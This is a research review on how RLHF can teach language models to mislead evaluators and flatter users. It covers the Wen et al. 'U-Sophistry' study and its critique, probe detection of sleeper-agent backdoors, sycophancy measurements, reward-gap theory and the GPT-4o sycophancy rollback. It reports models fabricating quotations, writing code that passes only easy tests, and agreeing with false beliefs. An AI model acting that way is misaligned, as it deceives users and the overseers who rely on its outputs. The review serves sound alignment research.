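These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse to train against, because the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges by imitating correct verdicts. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different and larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred the story from the verdict-only run in 42, close to an even split. In one of the settings where the gold model favoured the verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint trained with that judge began with the same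 line.

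## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead evaluators

Experiments with gold models involve no people, so they can't show whether a model that learns to exploit its reward also learns to fool human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. Evaluators with limited time approved more of a model's outputs after training than before, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. In December 2025, three other researchers reported that one of the tasks had a serious problem because, for most questions, the model in training had not seen enough text to work out the answer.

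### How the study trained and tested its models

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong answer from each question's four options. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems.

The starting models were Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 example programs. Each then went through reinforcement learning. For reading, there were two separate runs with different reward models:

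- The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The people who gave them had no time limit.
- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

The programming run rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the suite.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who were inaccurate or careless in a trial round, or who cheated. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and confidence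 above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

### Where the extra approval went

The study covered 250 questions per task. The arrows in the table show the change from before training to after it.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
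|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points.

These figures also show which outputs gained approval. Approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs that evaluators wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject. The error rate is the sum of those two shares. Adding the two equations gives

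change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in error rate + change in approval − change in correctness) / 2

For the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. In programming, it rose by about 14 points if correctness stayed level, which accounts for the whole rise in approval.

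The task-specific reward model did more damage to evaluators' accuracy. If correctness stayed level there too, evaluators accepted about 11 percentage points more wrong answers and rejected about 5 points more right ones. Their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The false positive rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both times, about 100 in each set of 250. With one verdict per question, the standard error of the change would be roughly 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

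Between 71% and 76% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers in the reading task, and 90% did in programming. The programming result is less certain because it comes from only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument or search the passage for the parts the argument mentioned.

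### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence in the reading task, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The starting model's arguments were easier to reject because they sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical mistakes were harder to spot.

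The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. One evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an obvious mistake. The trained model also used fewer functions and more complicated loops and conditions. This made the code harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests.

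Much of the programming result has a simple explanation. Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests, so a model can get better at passing both without learning anything about people. The less readable code needs another explanation, since the reward didn't depend on style.

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", and contrast it with deception that researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to carry out. They tested whether a method for detecting deliberate deception would also detect U-Sophistry. The method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Such a probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the programs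 from Wen and colleagues' trained model, the probe did little better than guessing.

They conclude that models deliberately trained to deceive are a poor test bed for detecting unintended deception. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) later stated in advance that a null result from its own probe would be interpreted the same way. But a probe can also fail because there is nothing to find. A sleeper agent has to recognize when to insert a flaw, whereas a model that has learned to pass easy tests may have no internal sign that its program would fail harder ones. In that case, "mislead" describes the effect on evaluators, not what the model knows.

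### The models trained on the oracle

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, using the answer key for reading and the full test suite for programming. Evaluators then judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and any increase in false positives was much smaller than after training on the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the arguments weren't convincing. In the programming task, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

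This control rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning makes outputs more misleading regardless of the reward. It also shows that the training code could improve correctness when the reward depended on it. But the two tasks support different conclusions about the cause.

In the reading task, the oracle reward depended only on which option the model chose, while the reward models also scored its argument. Switching to the oracle therefore made the reward accurate but also removed any reward for arguing well. Without that reward, training gives the model no push toward convincing arguments, whether its answer is right or wrong. To separate the effects of the two changes, an experimenter would need an oracle that also judged whether the argument was sound.

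The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards applied to the whole program and differed only in how many tests it had to pass. However, the imperfect reward contained no human labels. Wen and colleagues modelled it on how evaluators test programs, so the comparison measures the harm from checking too little, as people tend to do, but not the harm from training on people's actual verdicts.

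### What the model and its judge could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), later presented in the ICLR 2026 blog track, challenged the original study. The three researchers had planned to build on that study and first reran its reading experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Even the published starting model answered B 88.5% of the time.

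This led Chandna and colleagues to inspect the code, and they found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens. To see how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. It judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

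The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story. They could not distinguish accurate quotations from invented ones, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

Accuracy in the original experiment went from about 52% to about 50%. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the model was guessing both before and after training. A model that answered correctly whenever the shortened story allowed it and guessed the rest of the time would score 13.6% + 86.4% / 2, or about 57%, on the validation questions. If the oracle run used the same shortened stories, even a perfect reward could have raised accuracy by only about five points, apart from any gains from clues in the wording of the options. The rise in correctness in that run is therefore weak evidence of how much a good training signal could have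 taught the model.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, so that they could give the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the prompts to show the reward model which quotations really came from the story. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, reversing the original result.

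### How far the repaired experiment settles the matter

The repair changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new language model and prompts but again gave the language model shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain to 72%. But they had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and that no longer happened, so the new language model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove the pattern. This fits poorly with their statement that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, and it suggests that the original pattern was fragile.

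A larger gap is that Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. The main finding of Wen and colleagues was that people accepted far more of the wrong answers, not that accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and only human verdicts could show whether its arguments for those answers became more convincing after training, became less convincing, or stayed about the same. Chandna and colleagues plausibly argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can fool people in the same way, but a model can become more accurate on average and also more persuasive when it is wrong.

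They had limited computing resources, with each run using eight A100 processors for about three days, and they repaired only one of the three setups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problems because it was also trained without the stories.

Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming experiment and didn't rerun the training. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense code, which could account for some of the loss of readability. The researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The oracle run gives another reason to doubt it, if that run had the same limits, because evaluators became better calibrated when the reward required every test to pass.

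### The reply from the original team

The original team defended the experiment in a reply that appeared alongside the critique. They argued that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others can't. This is a better defense of truncation in general than of this particular cut. The story could have been several times longer without exceeding Llama 2's limit, and a developer who wanted correct answers would have reason to investigate a model that scored no better than chance.

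Their defence of the reward model is stronger. They said that withholding the story imitated a realistic situation, in which people don't have time to check every claim a model makes about a long article. Earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who couldn't read the passage. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. They also complain that the paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, though that model saw part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

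Even if one accepts this defence, it applies only to the judge. Evaluators are often short of time in practice, but that is no reason to withhold from the model the text it is supposed to explain.

The two sides also disagree about the word "unintended". The original team pointed out that they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception, or rewarded deception directly. Their reward models were deliberately flawed, but they argued that many rewards in ordinary use are flawed too, and that nothing in the design guaranteed the flaws would carry over to human evaluators. They regard intention as a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues answer that if a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize one, the model can only earn more reward by sounding convincing. They think this makes the study more like the experiments that induce deception on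 purpose.

In the reading experiment, people who had the passage and were paid to be right were fooled more often by a model that had trained against a judge without the passage. The critique doesn't dispute their verdicts, which are evidence that persuasiveness learned from a reward model can carry over to people. But given this setup, they are not good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the effect, or that it would be as large if the model could have learned to answer correctly instead. The programming result has held up better, although its reward came from two easy tests and its verdicts from ten students.

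Other researchers have sometimes cited the study without these conditions. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), published four months after the critique, credits the study with showing that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate. That wording is defensible because it claims only that this can happen. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, noting that models in real products have learned to mislead people, although in those cases companies were optimizing for feedback from users rather than from hired annotators.

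### Designing a comparison that isolates human error

Comparing human feedback with an oracle can show that human error caused a loss only if the model could have found the right answer and the judge could have recognized it. The reading experiment met neither condition during training. Varying the two conditions independently gives four possible experiments.

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model doesn't see the story |
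|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the full story** | The remaining loss comes from the judge's mistakes and from learning a proxy. Accuracy reached 72%. | The loss also includes what the judge couldn't check. Not tested by Chandna and colleagues. |
| **Model sees a fragment** | The model mostly has to guess, even with a good judge. Not tested by Chandna and colleagues. | The model guesses and the judge can't tell. Accuracy stayed near chance. |

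The top right experiment is the one that matches the original team's defence. It would pair a model that can answer correctly with a judge who can't check the answer, which is the situation people worry about as models take on harder work. If the model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, that would support the original claim much better than the existing reading experiment does.

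Even the top left experiment doesn't yet show how much accuracy is lost to imperfect feedback. Chandna and colleagues didn't train a model on the answer key under the repaired conditions, so they have no score to compare with their 72%. If training on the key would have reached 75%, using the reward model lost only 3 points, but if it would have reached 90%, the loss was 18 points, despite the large improvement.

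Running the oracle arm first would also help catch faults like the shortened stories. If a model trained on a perfect answer key still scores near 57% on questions that careful readers can answer, something other than human judgement is limiting it. Experimenters should find and remove that limit before comparing sources of feedback.

But giving evaluators the evidence doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts. In a human study in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the experimenter secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. The study compared people with their own earlier choices rather than with a gold label, so it measures how firmly they held their preferences, not how often they were wrong. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models and found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the reward signal. The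 formula for random flips gives a quarter, in the middle of that range. Scores on the usual accuracy test for reward models hardly changed, so a developer relying on it would have missed the damage.

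## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study judged answers to questions that somebody else had asked. Chatbot users often state a belief of their own, and a response can win their approval just by agreeing with it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a belief that is false or unsound.

### Separating sycophancy from legitimate agreement

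A model should often agree with its users. If someone says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model should confirm it, but experimenters who simply counted how often a model agrees would record this as a fault. On factual questions with known answers, they can use the answer key to identify false claims and count only agreement with those.

A model may also accept a false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge. To rule this out, researchers usually ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's belief added. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in the neutral version and 60% when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestion accounts for the 20-point drop. Some of that drop may not be a failure, since an uncertain model has some reason to give weight to the user's belief.

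In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how five AI assistants respond when a user suggests an answer. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user was only tentative. In another test, the user said that the assistant's answer didn't seem right and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

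### What people and a preference model chose

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in that feedback. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, on 23 features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a response when the other features were equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

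To test how persuasive false answers are scored, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they had a language model generate 4,096 arguments in its favor and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. They then used the preference model from Claude 2's training to compare these arguments with truthful corrections. For 95% of the misconceptions, the false argument scored higher than a bare correction, such as a remark that the claim seemed wrong. Much of this may reflect a preference for detail, because the bare correction gave no reasons. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false argument, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels the false argument scored higher 45% of the time.

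Crowd workers also chose between the false arguments and the explained corrections, without being able to look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues expected the workers' judgements to be more reliable because the workers weren't the users who held the beliefs. People who do hold a false belief might choose the argument for it more often.

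The study also compared the Claude 2 preference model with an oracle that always picked a truthful response if there was one. For each misconception, both selected from 4,096 responses written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the preference model and about 25% of the time with the oracle. The preference model's imperfect selection therefore accounts for about 50 percentage points. The remaining 25 come from the model that wrote the responses, since the oracle could fail only when none of the 4,096 was truthful.

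Sharma and colleagues also built a less sycophantic selector by adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the Claude 2 preference model scored. Averaged over all the misconceptions, selecting with the ordinary preference model made responses more truthful, adding the request did somewhat better, and the oracle did much better. The preference model could apparently detect some false arguments but gave truthfulness too little weight. The 50-point figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 33 misconceptions and relies on Claude 2 to classify which responses were truthful.

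More recent reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard leaderboard, on questions with known answers and found sycophancy. They could reduce a bias about length, or one against expressing uncertainty, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but this simple method did not correct sycophancy.

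### When optimization raises agreement

Optimizing against a reward model that sometimes favours sycophancy can make a model more or less sycophantic. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 preference model made responses less likely to repeat the mistake, while reinforcement learning during Claude 2's training made them more likely to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition that determines whether optimization increases or decreases sycophancy.

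They analyse the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let β be the optimization pressure, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The trained model gives a response y the probability

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training adds no responses that the starting model couldn't already produce.

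Now consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so the average of A is the share of responses that agree. Training changes this share by

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones, and agreement rises in exactly those cases. Under weak pressure the formula simplifies to

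change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the share of responses that agree before training. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. If it is positive, a small amount of optimization increases sycophancy.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with the user's mistake. Each of them earns a reward of 1.0, and each correction earns 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). At a pressure of 1, agreement rises to

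0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7e^0.5) = 41%

At a pressure of 4, it reaches 76%. The weak-pressure approximation gives a rise of 10.5 points at a pressure of 1, close to the exact 11.4.

A small change in the model is enough to make it more sycophantic. At a pressure of 4, the KL distance in this example is only 0.45 nats, while a long reinforcement learning run can cover hundreds. Sycophancy can therefore increase well before the overoptimization curves turn down. Best-of-n has a similar effect because the selector always picks an agreeing response if there is one. The chance that at least one response agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four responses and over 99% with 16.

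The general formula for best-of-n is

change in agreement = n × Cov(A, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. As n grows, U^(n−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring responses, so the result depends increasingly on whether those few agree or correct.

The factor p(1 − p) limits the increase in sycophancy when the starting model rarely agrees with the mistake. If only 1% of its responses agree, a pressure of 1 raises this to 1.6% in the example, and a pressure of 4 raises it to 7%. The factor is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the mistake or correct it.

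### How comparisons create the reward gap

The gap comes from comparisons in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Rearranged, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference between their scores as log-odds:

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance that people choose the agreeing response. Averaging both sides over all such mixed pairs gives the mean reward gap on the left. The gap therefore equals the average log-odds in favour of agreement. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, say nothing directly about it.

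The gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to people choosing the agreeing response 62% of the time, so a fairly modest preference in the labels can raise agreement from 30% to 76%. If annotators prefer whichever answer matches the user's stance, a reward model can learn to agree with users on both sides of a dispute, and collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side won't remove the bias.

The gap is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are polished and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the crude responses' log-odds of −4.6 pull the average down to about −0.1. Very weak optimization pressure would slightly reduce agreement, but a pressure of 1 raises it from 30% to 37%, because training almost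 eliminates the crude responses and the polished ones score higher than corrections. The mean gap is therefore a reliable guide to the direction of change only under weak pressure.

Equating the gap with the average log-odds also assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. When the fit is imperfect, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a positive gap only if the bias in the labels outweighs the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

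### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

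They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a different language model. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and decreased on prompts where it favoured correction. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The best-of-n result confirms that a gap measured on one model's responses can predict what happens to another's. It is not a strong test of the theory as a whole, because the same reward model both defined the groups and selected the responses. The experiment also used no new human labels, so it doesn't test whether mixed-pair comparisons created the gaps.

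The figure of 30% to 40% may not measure agreement alone. The two instructions could produce different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might reward the agreeing responses for their encouraging tone. They didn't control for length or sentiment. Some questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, had no false belief to correct. The reward models were also small compared with commercial systems, although the largest of the three did no better than the smallest.

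### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from rising is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, λ is 0.5 at any pressure, which cancels the gap exactly and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest in KL distance to the result of ordinary training. The penalty doesn't change the ranking of corrections against one another, so the model can still learn to write better ones.

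Applying the formula to each prompt separately would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps average agreement from rising, but the penalty will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Both versions also require a developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect when a response endorses them. A response can endorse a belief implicitly, for example by accepting the premise of a question. A model in training might exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

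Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. That result supports the general idea of penalizing agreement, but nobody has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

Even if the penalty works perfectly, it only returns agreement to the starting model's level, which isn't zero. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. They measured the correct answer's lead over a wrong one in log-odds, and how much that lead shrank when the prompt contained a claim for the wrong answer. They call this reduction the push. If a model gives the correct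 answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one 10%, the lead is log 8, or about 2.1. A claim that changes these probabilities to 60% and 30% reduces the lead to 0.7, a push of 1.4, but doesn't change the model's answer. The same push would change the answer of a model that started at 50% and 40%.

It is important to measure how strongly a user's claim influences a model because later training tends to make models more certain. A trained model may change its answers less often than the original while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Yao and colleagues found that claims in the prompt already influenced every base model they tested. Base models have only learned to predict text, yet a claim from a professor influenced them more than one from an unreliable source.

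Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user simply doubted an answer, base models mostly kept it. Every later version gave it up more often than its base model did, including versions that had been fine-tuned on example responses but not yet trained on preferences. Preference labels therefore can't be the only cause of this behaviour either.

Training directly on correctness can reduce sycophancy below the starting level, and one method does so without an answer key. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), a model answers a true-or-false question many times while the user presses for one answer. Each time, the model also predicts what share of its responses will say "true". It gets a higher reward for an answer that turns out to be more common than predicted, and it is also rewarded for accurate predictions. Training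 on this reward reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure, from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%.

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained a model on the correct answers, which reduced sycophancy about as much as their method without an oracle. The oracle added little in this comparison, presumably because the model already knew most of the answers. Their method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it doesn't protect against misconceptions the model itself holds.

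### How often preference data reward agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary preference data contain the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. They examined three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. They used a language model to rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether each claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

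The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claim about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
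| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the general claim that annotators teach models to flatter users.

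Chatbot Arena is the clearest exception. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, its voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, the largest margin in the table. These voters were judging answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture produces more sycophantic rewards than independent labelling, because people who hold a misconception will prefer responses that repeat it. The Arena result fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, since the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions.

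Even a preference for agreeing with correct claims may be harmful. If users are usually right in the training data, a reward model could learn to score agreement itself highly, even when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any reward models on the labels. Their margins also don't separate agreement from other qualities, so the more agreeable response may sometimes have won because it was clearer or more detailed.

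One training experiment used an AI judge in place of people. It tested 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Each value had two grading rubrics, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, a small Llama model trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, as one would expect if optimization amplifies a bias in the reward. But 3 points is a small effect for values chosen to produce one, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

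### User approval and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

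OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

These ratings differ from hired annotators' comparisons. Users rate responses to their own messages, so they may be judging whether a response supports what they already believe. They also usually see only one response, so they can't weigh agreement against a correction. An annotator comparing two responses to a stranger's message has less at stake and sees the alternative. OpenAI doesn't say whether its primary signal came from annotators, so the episode can't show that annotators' labels resist sycophancy. It does suggest that user approval can push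 a model towards agreement even when another part of the reward works against it.

The mean-gap condition shows how adding such a signal could reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1.0 point above corrections. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the combined gap is

1.0w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

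With these invented numbers, training reduces agreement when user ratings make up less than a third of the reward and increases it when they make up more. Giving user ratings more weight can therefore make the model more sycophantic even if neither signal changes.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, and the company didn't publish a version of the model trained without the user ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. Some of the change in GPT-4o could therefore have come from its new use of memory.

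OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the new reward also relied on user approval, so their reactions were likely to share its bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI began adding such tests after the rollback.

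## When the oracle itself is wrong

If an oracle shares a bias with the people it checks, it misses the mistakes that bias causes. The early users of the GPT-4o update, for example, probably shared a bias with the reward used to train it. If the oracle's mistakes differ from people's, an experimenter blames people for the oracle's errors.

### How oracle errors distort the result

Suppose people mislabel 20% of yes-or-no questions and the oracle mislabels 10%. When both are wrong about a question they give the same label, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Write h for the human error rate, o for the oracle's, and b for the share of questions that both get wrong. The human error rate that an experimenter measures is then

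measured error = h + o − 2b

With h at 20% and o at 10%, the result depends heavily on the overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong (b) | Measured human error |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 0% | 30% |
| Independently | 2% | 26% |
| People share half of the oracle's errors | 5% | 20% |
| People share all of the oracle's errors | 10% | 10% |

If people's errors are independent of the oracle's, the experimenter overestimates human error, because people correctly label most of the items the oracle gets wrong and the experimenter counts those labels as mistakes. If people share all of the oracle's errors, the experimenter misses half of their mistakes.

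Correcting the measured human error rate requires knowing both the oracle's error rate, o, and how much its errors overlap with people's. If the errors are independent, the true human error rate is h = (measured error − o) / (1 − 2o). With an oracle that is wrong on 10% of questions, this formula corrects a measured 26% to the true 20%. But if all the oracle's errors coincide with human errors, the measured rate is 10%, and the formula gives zero even though people are still wrong on 20% of questions. If the overlap is unknown, the experimenter can conclude only that human error is within o of the measured rate, which for a measured 26% means between 16% and 36%.

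The harm from imperfect feedback is measured as the difference between two models' scores, so it also matters whether the oracle's error rates are the same for both. In the invented example, the oracle arm is right on 72% of questions and the human arm on 61%, a gap of 11 points. If the oracle accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones from either model, the gap is multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.8, and measures 8.8 points. But the oracle arm was trained on the oracle's verdicts and may have learned to exploit its errors. If the oracle rejects no right answers but accepts 20% of that arm's wrong answers and only 5% of the human arm's, the measured gap is nearly 15 points. If those two rates are swapped, it is less than 5.

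### Gold reward models

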